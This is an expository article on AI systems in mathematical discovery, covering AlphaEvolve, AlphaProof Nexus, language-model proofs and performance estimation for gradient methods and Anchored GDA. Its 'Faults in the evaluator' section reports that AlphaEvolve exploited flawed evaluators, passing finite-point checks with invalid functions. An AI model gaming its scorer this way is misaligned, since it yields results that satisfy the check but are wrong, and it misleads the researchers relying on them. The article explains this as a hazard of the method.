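AlphaEvolve applies the loop to larger programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues including Terence Tao, compares it with its predecessor as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model rewrites | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | can be hours, on many processors |
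| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Benefit from a larger model | none | yes |
| Measures it can optimize | one | several at once |

Searching among programs helps when the best objects have short descriptions. Suppose we want a graph with 50 vertices, no triangles, no cycles of length four and as many edges as possible. A traditional search adds and removes edges one at a time and can easily get stuck at an irregular graph that no single change improves. Few short programs produce such graphs, but a short program can produce the best graph, a highly symmetric one that Hoffman and Singleton discovered.

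When a good mathematical object has no short description, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for it instead of programs that construct it directly. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and is scored on the quality of what it finds. One slow call to the language model can then start a fast search through millions of candidates.

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would steer the system towards valid solutions. The two accounts are compatible because an evaluator that is quick to write can still take a long time to get right.

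### A trial on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, some of them already solved. It matched the best known result on most, improved on it in several and fell short in others.

One of the problems, stated in terms of probability, is about the sum of two numbers drawn independently from the same distribution on an interval of length 1/2. The sum lies in an interval of length 1, so its density averages 1 there, and the problem is to find how low the peak of that density can be. A distribution with an explicit formula gives a peak of π/2, about 1.571, which mathematicians once conjectured to be the minimum. Before AlphaEvolve, they had narrowed the answer down to between 1.28 and 1.50992.

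The peak for any distribution is an upper bound on the minimum. If the distribution's density is a step function with steps of equal width, the density of the sum consists of straight segments and peaks at one of the corners, so a computer can find the peak exactly. AlphaEvolve repeatedly found upper bounds below 1.50992. The cheapest way was to run it many times with a small language model, which cost a few dollars in model fees in total.

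The lower bound of 1.28 applies to every distribution, so no single example can improve it. Georgiev and colleagues note that for many of their problems AlphaEvolve could help with only one of the two bounds, because it finds examples and does not prove general statements. The same limit applies to convergence rates. The single problem L = xy shows that the new schedule cannot guarantee a rate faster than 1/t, but proving the O(1/t) guarantee requires an argument that covers all convex-concave problems.

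Records of this kind can be beaten quickly. According to Georgiev and colleagues, by November 2025 further work had improved some of the results that DeepMind announced with AlphaEvolve earlier that year. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or surpassed AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### Faults in the evaluator

A search that maximizes a score also exploits any mistake in the score, which Georgiev and colleagues call the "cheating phenomenon". Some of their evaluators checked a condition that had to hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, at only finitely many points, and AlphaEvolve found functions that passed the check but didn't meet the condition. Other evaluators relied on cheap language models, whose answers were sometimes wrong.

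To illustrate the first fault, suppose an evaluator tests whether a function is ever negative by checking x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function −sin²(10πx) is zero at all of these points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes. A finer grid would catch this function but not −sin²(1000πx).

This cannot happen with Lean, because a proof that a function is never negative has to cover every x. The corresponding risk for AlphaProof Nexus is that the formal statement does not express the intended question, as happened with the two Erdős problems about density.

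Hints from researchers can also improve a search greatly. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for small Nikodym sets in a plane with q² points, where q is the square of a prime. In such a plane, a set is Nikodym if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. When the researchers told it that a construction leaving out about q^(3/2) points existed, it immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and it later reached the full number. For q = 10,201, with constants set to 1, q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about a million.

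The Lean file for Anchored GDA contained a similar hint, since the theorem to prove included the rate O(1/t). A formal theorem has to include some target, but the Nikodym experiment suggests that supplying the right one is a substantial contribution.

### From a formula to a proof

AlphaEvolve can also search for a formula that works for infinitely many cases, which is closer to what the Anchored GDA problem required. Georgiev and colleagues used it this way for Kakeya sets. In a p × p × p grid, where p is a prime and counting wraps round so that 0 follows p − 1, a Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a complete line in every direction. The aim is again to use as few points as possible.

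For every prime p that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, AlphaEvolve found a Kakeya set with

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. At p = 5 this is 53 of the 125 points in the grid, and at p = 13 it is 697 of 2,197. The improvement was small. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms, followed by an error term that could grow in proportion to p.

The evaluator scored each formula by its average performance on many large primes. Such tests can reveal a bad formula, but they can't prove that a formula works for untested primes. Georgiev and colleagues therefore gave the construction to Deep Think, a Google system that reasons in ordinary language, which proved that it works and derived the number of points. AlphaProof then translated the proof into Lean.

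This sequence failed in four dimensions. AlphaEvolve again found a good construction, but Deep Think's proof led to elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. The researchers also had no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so they checked the proof by hand.

AlphaEvolve's first Nikodym sets in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that Deep Think had difficulty analysing. The researchers simplified the idea, added a probabilistic argument and obtained sets smaller than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous record.

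Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve does best at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but take effort to find because they require the right combination of standard ideas. They consider it poorly suited to problems that need a deep new insight. The new schedule for Anchored GDA seems to belong to the first group, since it combines familiar powers of t with a familiar factor of 1/K. However, its proof did not exist in any form that an evaluator could have scored.

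### A finite object behind a general theorem

A search for a finite object sometimes leads to a theorem about infinitely many cases. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) used AlphaEvolve this way in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* to show that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately.

One of these problems is MAX-4-CUT, which asks for a division of a graph's vertices into four groups so that as many edges as possible join different groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a huge class of other problems. Earlier researchers had proved that guaranteeing more than 98.83% of the best possible number of edges is also NP-hard. Nagda and colleagues lowered this figure to 98.7%, showing that slightly weaker guarantees are NP-hard too.

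Their proof starts from systems of equations of the form x + y + z ≡ b (mod 4). Given a large system, it is NP-hard even to distinguish the case where nearly all the equations can hold at once from the case where barely more than the quarter satisfied by random guessing can. The proof replaces each equation with a copy of one small graph, called a gadget, whose cuts reflect whether the equation holds. A sufficiently accurate approximation for MAX-4-CUT would then distinguish the two cases, and the gadget's properties determine how accurate it must be.

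AlphaEvolve searched for the gadget by optimizing a substitute score, because the percentage in the theorem depends too indirectly on the gadget to be optimized directly. The final gadget has 19 variables, each with four possible values, so a complete check covers about 4¹⁹ cases, or 275 billion. That was far too slow to do during a search, so Nagda and colleagues also had AlphaEvolve rewrite the checking program, making it about 10,000 times faster. They then checked the finished gadgets again by brute force, so the theorem does not depend on the rewritten program.

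Nagda and colleagues used the same method on the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest tour through a set of places. They used a gadget of 12 vertices and 20 edges to show that it is NP-hard to guarantee a tour within a factor of 111/110 of the shortest. The previous record was 117/116. They also improved on all earlier gadgets for MAX-3-CUT, but a proof by a different method had already given a stronger result.

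In each case, AlphaEvolve found one finite object, and people wrote a separate argument that extended its properties to graphs of every size. The gadget for MAX-4-CUT, for example, is a small graph that is of interest mainly because of that argument.

A similar division of labour would have been possible for Anchored GDA if somebody had first supplied the right lemmas. Suppose that K²α(t)² ≈ a/t and β(t) ≈ b/t for large t. As calculated earlier, the recurrences in the new proof give the rate O(1/t) whenever b + 1/2 − a/2 is larger than 1. A score-based search would then find suitable values of a and b immediately, as would a person working by hand. But the condition depends on recurrences from the agent's proof, and finding those recurrences was most of the work.

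### A score and a yes-or-no check

Tsoukalas and colleagues call the difference between AlphaEvolve's numerical score and their own system's yes-or-no check "fundamental". A numerical score can guide a search long before it reaches its best value. A cap set of 500 cards, for example, is better than one of 496 and is also a correct cap set. Georgiev and colleagues found that a smoother score can work better still. One of their problems asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every cylinder touches every other. The search was faster and more successful when the score used the distances between cylinders instead of the number that touch, which stays the same when two cylinders move closer together without meeting.

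Unfinished proofs have no such number. Counting the gaps would not work, because the file the user submits has only one gap, where the entire proof should be, so it would rank above a sketch that divides the theorem into five lemmas and proves three of them, leaving two gaps.

Agent (D) uses the Elo ratings described earlier instead of a score. The language model that judges the sketches is also warned about a form of overfitting, in which a sketch relies on brute-force computation that would not extend to the full theorem.

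These ratings are much less reliable than AlphaEvolve's scores. The size of a cap set is an objective measure, whereas an Elo rating depends on how a language model judges a sketch against other sketches. In the failed searches, some of the highest-rated sketches hid the whole difficulty in one gap.

Such mistakes cost money but do not lead to false theorems, because the rating plays no part in the final check. AlphaEvolve's evaluator has to both guide the search and judge the results, so its errors can end up in a result unless someone checks that result separately, as Nagda and colleagues did.

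According to Tsoukalas and colleagues, agent (D) takes several components from the older system AlphaEvolve, including the shared database of sketches and the randomly chosen instructions in the prompt. They do not give a complete list.

### What test runs could not have settled

If AlphaEvolve were given the Anchored GDA problem, the evaluator might run each proposed schedule on L = xy for 1,000 steps and score it higher the smaller its final error. The best possible score would go to the schedule described earlier, which reaches the solution of L = xy in exactly two steps but is useless on other problems.

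Restricting the search to sensible formulas would not remove the problem. Suppose α(t) = c/√t and β(t) = b/t for large t, so the search only chooses b and c. By the earlier calculations, if 2b − c² > 1, a long run on L = xy from a starting distance of 1 brings t‖G(z(t))‖² close to b²/c². The new schedule with γ = 2 has b = 2 and c = 1, which gives 4. A search for the best score would move b and c towards 1, where the limit is also close to 1.

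Tuning the schedule to one problem in this way makes it fail on slightly steeper ones. On L = Kxy, the rate 1/t requires 2b − c²K² to be larger than 1. With b = 1.01 and c = 1, the schedule loses this rate once K exceeds about 1.01, and it does not converge at all once K reaches about 1.42.

A better evaluator would include many values of K, and the search might then find that c should be proportional to 1/K, or even find the published formulas. But the score would still depend on a finite list of problems and a finite number of steps. A schedule that follows the published formulas for 1,000 steps and then sets the anchor weight to zero would get exactly the same score as the published schedule in any test of 1,000 steps. After that it is plain GDA, and on L = xy its squared gradient norm rises from about 0.004 at step 1,000 to about 4 at step 1,000,000, four times its initial value.

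That schedule is artificial, but it shows that the score measures only the steps that were tested. A longer test covers more steps but still leaves all later ones unchecked, so test runs can help rank schedules but cannot prove the bound.

AlphaEvolve could still have supplied a formula for another system to prove, as it did for the Kakeya sets. But this two-stage approach chooses the formula without regard to how hard the proof will be, and the proof for four-dimensional Kakeya sets was too hard for AlphaProof. Agent (D) worked on the schedule and the proof together, so it could change the formulas if it had difficulty with the proof.

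### Conjectures from one system and proofs from another

Tsoukalas and colleagues also used the two systems in sequence on the graph reconstruction conjecture, which dates from the mid-twentieth century. AlphaEvolve helped find statements, and AlphaProof Nexus tried to prove them. According to the conjecture, every finite graph with at least three vertices is determined by a collection of unlabeled cards, one for each vertex, showing what remains of the graph when that vertex and its edges are removed. The cards do not identify the missing vertex.

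Some information, such as the number of edges, is easy to recover. In a graph with n vertices, each edge is missing from only the two cards that leave out one of its ends, so it appears on n − 2 cards. Adding up the edges on all the cards and dividing by n − 2 gives the number of edges in the graph. This fails with two vertices because both cards contain a single point whether or not an edge joins the vertices, which is why the conjecture starts at three.

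AlphaEvolve experiments helped the team formulate two variants of the conjecture for bipartite graphs, whose vertices fall into two groups with edges only between the groups. The experiments also produced a proposed algorithm for rebuilding a graph from its cards. Such an algorithm suits a score-based search because an evaluator can count how many test graphs it rebuilds correctly. Success on test graphs does not prove that the algorithm always works, which remains a conjecture.

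AlphaProof Nexus completely proved one of the two bipartite variants. It did not prove that the full algorithm works, but its unfinished sketches clarified the structure of the problem and helped the team simplify the conjectures from the AlphaEvolve experiments.

In 1996, Graffiti, a computer program that generates conjectures, produced one about spanning trees, which connect all the vertices of a graph without forming any cycles. The conjecture relates the largest number of leaves such a tree can have to properties of the neighbourhoods of the graph's vertices. AlphaProof Nexus proved it three decades later.

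### Whether AI mainly finds counterexamples

Results from late 2026 do not support the impression that AI's strength in mathematics lies in finding objects, especially counterexamples. That impression could come from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which became known for finding objects.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong dated 2 December, reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems in the last few months. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models. It makes a claim about infinitely many zeros of one function, so its proof is a general argument and not a counterexample.

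On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 78 of these results, or 21%, were counterexamples, while most were general proofs. That percentage covers only the model's successes, out of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave it, so it does not show whether counterexamples were easier for the model than proofs.

This count is also narrower than a count of all constructions. A counterexample is a construction that refutes a general claim, but a construction can also show that something exists, as the agent's set for Erdős problem #741(ii) did. Neither that set nor the schedule for Anchored GDA would qualify as a counterexample.

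## Earlier computer-aided work in optimization theory

About a decade before AlphaProof Nexus, researchers in optimization began using computers to choose an algorithm's parameters and prove its convergence rate. Their main tool is performance estimation, which Yoel Drori and Marc Teboulle introduced in 2014. It turns the analysis of an algorithm into the optimization problem of finding the function, among all those of a given kind, on which the algorithm does worst after N steps.

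Most of this work concerns minimizing a single function f, with no opposing player. Below, f is convex, its gradient has Lipschitz constant K, and the error is f(x) minus the minimum value of f. Gradient descent takes x to x − (h/K)∇f(x), so h is the step size in units of 1/K. The textbook choice, h = 1, gives an error of order 1/N after N steps.

### A finite problem

There are infinitely many functions to search through, but N steps of gradient descent depend on f only through its gradients at the points visited. One can therefore forget the rest of f and search over short lists of values and gradients, as long as each list comes from some function of the right kind. Every such function satisfies, for any two points x and y,

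f(x) ≥ f(y) + ⟨∇f(y), x − y⟩ + ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖²/(2K).

In *Smooth Strongly Convex Interpolation and Exact Worst-case Performance of First-order Methods* (2015), Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur proved the converse. If a finite list satisfies this inequality for every pair of points, some convex function with Lipschitz constant K has those values and gradients. Searching over such lists then gives the true worst case. Drori and Teboulle's final formulation had used only some of the pairs, which can make the bound larger than necessary.

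The inequalities contain the points and gradients only through their inner products. These go into a table called a Gram matrix, and everything in the problem is linear in its entries and in the function values. The matrix must also be positive semidefinite, which guarantees that vectors with those inner products exist, as *On the worst-case complexity of the gradient method with exact line search* (2016) explains. The result is a semidefinite program, which standard software solves numerically. If the vectors have fewer than N + 2 coordinates, the program may overestimate the worst case, but its answer is still a valid upper bound, as Grimmer and Wang note in *Implicit Primal-Dual Guarantees in Unconstrained First-Order Minimization* (2026).

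Every semidefinite program has a dual, whose unknowns here are nonnegative weights, one for each inequality. If the weighted inequalities add up to a bound on the error, apart from squared terms that can only strengthen it, the weights prove that bound. Taylor and Bach point out in *Stochastic first-order methods* (2019) that any solution of the original program, even a poor one, gives a function on which the algorithm's error is a lower bound on the worst case, while any solution of the dual gives an upper bound. With the software that Goujaud, Moucer and colleagues describe in *PEPit* (2022), users need not set up either program by hand. They write the algorithm almost as they would to run it.

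### One gradient step

The smallest case is a single step with h = 1. Take K = 1 and place the minimum at 0, with f(0) = 0. Write f₀ and g₀ for the value and gradient at the starting point x₀, and f₁ and g₁ for those at x₁ = x₀ − g₀. The three points x₀, x₁ and 0 give six inequalities, of which three are enough:

f₀ ≥ f₁ + ½‖g₀‖² + ½‖g₁‖²,

0 ≥ f₀ − ⟨g₀, x₀⟩ + ½‖g₀‖²,

0 ≥ f₁ − ⟨g₁, x₁⟩ + ½‖g₁‖².

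Give each of them the weight 1/2 and add them up. The value f₀ cancels, and the rest rearranges to

f₁ ≤ ‖x₀‖²/6 − ‖x₀ − (3/2)(g₀ + g₁)‖²/6 − ‖g₀ − g₁‖²/8.

The two squares can only lower the right-hand side, so f₁ is at most ‖x₀‖²/6. For general K, the error after one step is at most K‖x₀ − x*‖²/6, where x* is a minimizer.

The squares also show which function is the worst case. Both are zero only when g₀ and g₁ equal x₀/3, so the slope must be the same before and after the step. Starting from x₀ = 1, this happens for the function that equals x²/2 between −1/3 and 1/3 and continues outside that interval as straight lines with slope ±1/3. The step goes from 1 to 2/3, where the function is exactly 1/6, so no proof can give a bound smaller than 1/6.

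For N steps with h = 1, the exact worst case is K‖x₀ − x*‖²/(4N + 2). Each N requires a separate program, and the solver returns only decimals, so someone has to recognize the formula from those values and prove it for every N.

### Letting the computer choose the steps

The step size can be an unknown too. For one step with h between 0 and 2, the worst case (again with K = 1 and a starting distance of 1) is the larger of

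1/(2 + 4h) and (1 − h)²/2.

The first number comes from a function with a long straight slope, where a short step makes little progress. The second comes from x²/2, where a long step overshoots. Both equal 1/8 at h = 3/2, so the best single step is 1.5 times as long as the textbook step and improves the guarantee from 1/6 to 1/8.

With several steps, the search becomes much harder because the constraints contain products of unknown step sizes and unknown inner products, so the problem is no longer a semidefinite program. Kim and Fessler nevertheless used performance estimation in 2016 to find good coefficients for methods that may also use momentum, which carries over part of the previous movement. Their optimized gradient method halves the guaranteed error of Nesterov's classical accelerated method, and Drori proved a year later that no method using only values and gradients has a better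 guarantee.

Das Gupta, Van Parys and Ryu used branch-and-bound for gradient descent without momentum. This technique divides the range of possible parameters into boxes, bounds how good the parameters in each box could be, and discards boxes that cannot contain the best ones. The result is a schedule with a numerical certificate that it is the best for its length. *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent* (Ye and Liu, 2026) describes schedules of up to 25 steps, while *Silver rate is sharp for gradient descent* (Jeong and Hong, 2026) gives the limit as 50. Finding such a schedule is much the same task as the one DeepMind set for Anchored GDA, except that the number of steps is fixed in advance.

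Such experiments suggested that occasional very long steps could beat the rate 1/N. Jason Altschuler had already found the best two- and three-step schedules for functions with extra curvature in a 2018 master's thesis. Benjamin Grimmer then proved that repeating a pattern with long steps improves the constant in the 1/N bound, using performance estimation to certify the patterns. In 2023 Grimmer, Shu and Wang reached 1/N^1.0564, although only for the best point found along the way and under an extra assumption on f. At about the same time, Altschuler and Parrilo found the silver schedule, which gives

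error = O(1/N^p) with p = log₂(1 + √2) ≈ 1.2716.

The schedule is simple to write down. Each version consists of two copies of the previous one with a longer step between them:

| Steps | Values of h |
|---|---|
| 1 | √2 |
| 3 | √2, 2, √2 |
| 7 | √2, 2, √2, 2 + √2, √2, 2, √2 |

The middle step of the last row is about 3.41. On x²/2, that step alone would move the point to the other side of the minimum, 2.41 times as far away. But the three steps before it together shrink the distance to 17%, as do the three after it, so the whole schedule leaves about 7% of the original distance. With constants set to 1, reaching an error of 10⁻⁶ takes about 52,000 steps at the silver rate and a million at the rate 1/N.

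Researchers used computers here to explore short schedules. They themselves found the recursion and proved that it works for every length of the form 2^k − 1, and later work covered the lengths in between. The branch-and-bound schedules closely match the recursive ones of Grimmer, Shu and Wang, which was the main evidence that no better schedules existed.

These schedules require the user to choose N before starting. Zhang, Lee, Du and Chen constructed a single infinite schedule that works whenever the user stops, but at the slower rate 1/t^1.1195. The Anchored GDA theorem also uses a schedule that doesn't depend on when the run ends.

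### Negative steps in min-max problems

Step sizes alone can also rescue plain GDA, as Shugart and Altschuler showed in *Negative stepsizes make gradient-descent-ascent converge* (2025). On L = xy, plain GDA moves outward for every nonzero step size, positive or negative, as long as x and y use the same one. Suppose instead that x uses h and y uses −h, and that they swap at the next step. The two steps are

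(x, y) → (x − hy, y − hx) → ((1 − h²)x, (1 − h²)y).

For h between 0 and 1, every pair of steps moves the point straight towards the solution, although at each step one side seems to move in the wrong direction. This example requires two lines of algebra and no computer search. In minimization, by contrast, Jeong and Hong proved that negative steps can improve on the silver schedule by at most a constant factor.

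### The first proofs with language models

In August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro a question from a paper by Guy Barzilai and Ohad Shamir. The question was whether gradient descent with a constant step size h produces a convex curve when f is plotted against the number of steps, meaning that no step lowers f by more than the step before it. The first version of the paper showed that the curve is convex for h up to 1 and can fail to be convex for h above 1.75. GPT-5 Pro proved convexity for h up to 1.5, and Bubeck checked the proof. A revised version of the paper had already proved convexity up to 1.75, so the model's result was new only relative to the first version.

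The bound of 1.5 has a proof of exactly the form that performance estimation produces. With K = 1, take the pairwise inequality for (x₀, x₁), (x₁, x₀) and (x₂, x₁), give them the weights 2, 1 and 1, and add. The result implies

(f₀ − f₁) − (f₁ − f₂) ≥ (3/2 − h)‖g₀ − g₁‖²,

and the right-hand side is not negative if h is at most 3/2. A specialist with the older software could have found this too.

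Two months later came a problem that specialists had tried and failed to solve. Nesterov's accelerated method, from 1983, adds momentum to gradient descent and reaches the rate 1/N². The function values converge to the minimum, but if f has many minimizers, the points might in principle drift among them forever. Jang and Ryu (2025), in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, proved that they settle on one. (Ernest Ryu also co-wrote the 2019 paper on Anchored GDA and the branch-and-bound paper.)

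They started, as the 2019 paper had, with a differential equation for infinitely small steps. For each minimizer z there is a known energy

t²(f(X) − f*) + ½‖tX′ + 2(X − z)‖²

that never increases along the path X(t), where X′ is the velocity and f* the minimum. Suppose the path keeps returning close to two different minimizers, a and b. Subtracting the energy for b from that for a cancels the terms with f and the squared velocity. What is left forces ‖X − a‖² − ‖X − b‖² to converge to a single number. But near a this difference is about −‖a − b‖², and near b it is about +‖a − b‖², so a and b must be the same point.

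GPT-5 Pro produced the argument over many rounds. About 80% of its suggestions were wrong. Jang and Ryu discarded those, kept what was sound and chose which leads to follow. Ryu and several colleagues had missed the subtraction in earlier attempts. When given the continuous proof, the model adapted it to the actual algorithm, which Jang and Ryu think they could have done themselves in a day or two. They later found that a single prompt, with a hint to consider pairs of possible limit points, produced a correct proof on the third try.

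The two of them checked the proof by hand, but their experience shows that this can miss errors. An early version of the paper also had partial results for weaker damping, which they had examined less closely because these were not the main point. They later found an error that invalidated those results completely.

### The race to the silver exponent

By the summer of 2026, language models were producing complete proofs. One of these proofs concerns the silver schedule. Altschuler and Parrilo had conjectured that its exponent was the best possible, but the only limit anyone had proved for schedules with a fixed number of steps was the general 1/N² bound, which applies to every method that uses function values and gradients.

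On 12 August, Ma and Chen (2026) showed in *A lower bound for stepsize-based acceleration of gradient descent* that choosing step sizes alone cannot give gradient descent a 1/N² convergence rate. For every schedule of nonnegative steps and every exponent above 1.932, some function keeps the error above a constant times 1/N to that exponent. Ma and Chen gave GPT-5.6 Sol Pro the goal and the broad strategy of designing a bad path first and then finding a convex function that produces it. The model developed the rest of the proof over several attempts. Ma and Chen reviewed and revised the proof, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to formalize it in Lean.

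Several groups quickly lowered the exponent to 1.450, and on 8 September Ye and Liu reached the silver exponent itself, up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of N. In these proofs the bad function turns the path into a new direction at selected long steps. The exponent is

log₂(1 + √(1 + c)),

where c measures how much the short steps between two long ones weaken the construction. The earlier function had c = 2, which gives 1.450, because its gradient pointed in one fixed direction between long steps. Ye and Liu had the idea of bending the path there, so that the next long step carries the point further. They took it to ChatGPT-6 Astra, and through several rounds of detailed calculation they arrived with the model at a function whose gradient turns along a circular arc and for which c comes as close to 1 as one likes. In November Jeong and Hong removed the remaining factor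 and extended the result to negative steps, with AI tools assisting in writing and checking the proofs.

People contributed less to the proof in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026). The paper shows that minimizing a convex function of d variables using only its values, without gradients, can take nearly d² evaluations. Kerger writes that GPT-5.6 Sol Pro solved the problem, "not the author of this paper". Kerger checked the proof and also verified it in Lean.

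### From decimals to formulas

Other work in 2026 combined language models with performance estimation. Peppy, the workflow by Suh and colleagues, starts from the numerical weights for one fixed N. It adds up the weighted inequalities one step at a time, which gives a quantity V that starts at zero and never increases. The language model then looks for a short formula for V at step k, valid for every k and N. If it finds one, the proof reduces to checking that V at step k + 1 is no larger than at step k. SymPy, a symbolic algebra program, can verify the identities.

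With GPT-6 Astra, this procedure recovered known bounds in all 30 test runs. It also proved conjectures that Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur had read off from their numerical results about ten years earlier, including exact bounds for Nesterov's method. For the version of that method with the simplest coefficients, the worst-case error is

2K‖x₀ − x*‖²/((N + 2)(N + 3)).

At N = 1 this is 1/6, the same as for gradient descent with h = 1, because the first step is an ordinary gradient step. At N = 100 it is about 1/5,250, compared with 1/402 for gradient descent with h = 1. Suh and colleagues specified the rate for the model to prove in these cases, as the Lean file for Anchored GDA did. They also had to edit the longer proofs to make them readable.

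An agent in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) went through similar stages when it proved lower bounds for the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a method for minimizing a function over a restricted set. It estimated the constants numerically, derived closed formulas for them, and then wrote the proof. *The exact worst-case asymptotic rate of Nesterov acceleration for strongly convex optimization* (2026) also reports using AI tools for arguments, numerical tests and machine-checked proofs.

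### What AlphaProof Nexus did differently

Performance estimation can say something about Anchored GDA as well, as long as t is fixed. Take K = 1, γ = 2 and a starting distance of 1. The first step has size 1/√2 and the anchor does not yet pull, so

‖G(z(1))‖² ≤ ‖z(1) − z*‖² = 1 − √2⟨G(z(0)), z(0) − z*⟩ + ½‖G(z(0))‖² ≤ 1.5.

The argument uses the Lipschitz bound twice and monotonicity once, with weights 1, 1/2 and √2. The resulting bound of 1.5 is the exact worst case, since L = xy reaches it at the first step, whereas the published theorem allows 35,000. This calculation covers only t = 1, while the proof by Surina and colleagues combines the same kinds of inequality more loosely to cover every t.

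The table compares how different approaches get from a problem to a general theorem.

| | Steps covered | Output | Who guesses the general formula | Who checks the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance estimation | one fixed N | numbers | people, afterwards | people |
| Branch-and-bound | one fixed N | numbers, including the schedule | people, afterwards | numerical certificate |
| Jang and Ryu | the limit of all steps | written proof | no rate formula needed | people |
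| Peppy | every N | formulas | language model | SymPy and people |
| Ma and Chen | every N | written proof | language model | people and Lean |
| AlphaProof Nexus | every t | formulas, including the schedule | the agent | Lean |

A solver satisfies the equations in a numerical certificate only up to rounding error, so its weights give a strict proof only after someone replaces them with exact numbers, as with the three weights of 1/2 above.

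The older tools find the exact worst case and a function that attains it, so their users know when a bound can't be improved further. Nexus did not look for either. The Anchored GDA theorem required only that some constant exist.

Tsoukalas and colleagues asked Nexus for formulas covering all t from the outset, unlike the branch-and-bound approach. Their agent also worked in Lean throughout, whereas Ma and Chen and Kerger formalized proofs that already existed in ordinary language.

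The most similar system is probably the one Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta present in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026), which appeared three months after the Nexus paper. Among other results, the system produced a new algorithm, the lemniscate accelerated gradient method, with formulas for its coefficients and a proof of its convergence rate. Here too, the Lean version came last. It has 7,384 lines in 22 files.

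## How strong and how new the result is

Among algorithms for convex-concave min-max problems, O(1/t) is a middling rate. Plain GDA can diverge, extragradient and optimistic GDA reach O(1/t), and the best methods reach O(1/t²). The new theorem improves the proven rate for Anchored GDA from slightly slower than O(1/t) to O(1/t).

### The rival methods

In symbols, the trial point z′(t) and the real step of the extragradient method are

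z′(t) = z(t) − αG(z(t)),

z(t+1) = z(t) − αG(z′(t)).

On L = xy, each such step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by 1 − α² + α⁴, which is less than 1 for every α between 0 and 1. With α = 1/2 and a starting distance of 1, the squared gradient norm falls below 10⁻⁶ after 67 steps, compared with about four million for Anchored GDA with the new schedule.

The two methods nevertheless have the same worst-case rate, because extragradient is slow on problems much flatter than its step size allows for. For L = κxy with a small κ and α still 1/2, the squared gradient norm after t steps is about κ²e^(−κ²t/4), which is about 1.5/t when κ = 2/√t. Such a problem exists for every large t, so extragradient with this step size can't have a guarantee better than O(1/t).

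Specialists took several years to prove that optimistic GDA achieves O(1/t) at the last iterate. It was easy to show that at least one iterate is good, and a 2019 bound does this for the best iterate. Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis (2020), in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games*, then showed that the last iterate is not much worse than the best one. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, covered both extragradient and optimistic GDA on problems with constraints.

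The faster method of Yoon and Ryu, the extra anchored gradient method (EAG), adds an anchor to both halves of the extragradient step:

z′(t) = z(t) + β(t)(z(0) − z(t)) − αG(z(t)),

z(t+1) = z(t) + β(t)(z(0) − z(t)) − αG(z′(t)),

with β(t) = 1/(t + 2). The combination is faster because of the ratio β/α, which determines how far the anchor shifts the solution. In Anchored GDA, the step size α has to shrink like 1/√t to contain the outward drift, so β/α falls only like 1/√t. The trial step removes the drift, so α can stay constant. Then β/α falls like 1/t and its square like 1/t².

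Yoon and Ryu's proof for a version with slightly varying steps uses a quantity that never increases,

V(t) = A(t)‖G(z(t))‖² + B(t)⟨G(z(t)), z(t) − z(0)⟩,

where A(t) grows like t² and B(t) like t. By monotonicity, V(t) is at least A(t)‖G(z(t))‖² − B(t)‖G(z(t))‖‖z(0) − z*‖. If V(t) is to stay below its starting value, ‖G(z(t))‖ can be at most of order B(t)/A(t), or 1/t.

They also proved that no method of this general type can do better. For any algorithm that builds every point from the starting point and a combination of earlier gradients, there is a problem on which the squared gradient norm stays above a constant times K²/t².

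EAG needs a second gradient evaluation per step to achieve its rate, but this is a small drawback. For K = 1 and a starting distance of 1, Yoon and Ryu's best simple bound is 27/((t + 1)(t + 2)), which guarantees an error of 10⁻⁶ after about 5,200 steps, or 10,400 gradients. Later methods avoid the second evaluation by reusing the gradient from the previous trial point. Quoc Tran-Dinh and Yang Luo's anchored Popov method did this in 2021. The full method of Sohrabi and colleagues, called GOMA, also does this and has the bound 264/(t + 6)² for these values, so about 16,000 gradients guarantee the same error.

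| Method | Gradients per step | Worst-case squared gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GDA | 1 | can grow |
| Extragradient | 2 | 1/t |
| Optimistic GDA | 1 new, 1 stored | 1/t |
| Anchored GDA, 2019 schedule | 1 | 1/t^(2−2p), with p > 1/2 |
| Anchored GDA, new schedule | 1 | 1/t |
| EAG | 2 | 1/t² |
| Anchored Popov, GOMA | 1 new, 1 stored | 1/t² |

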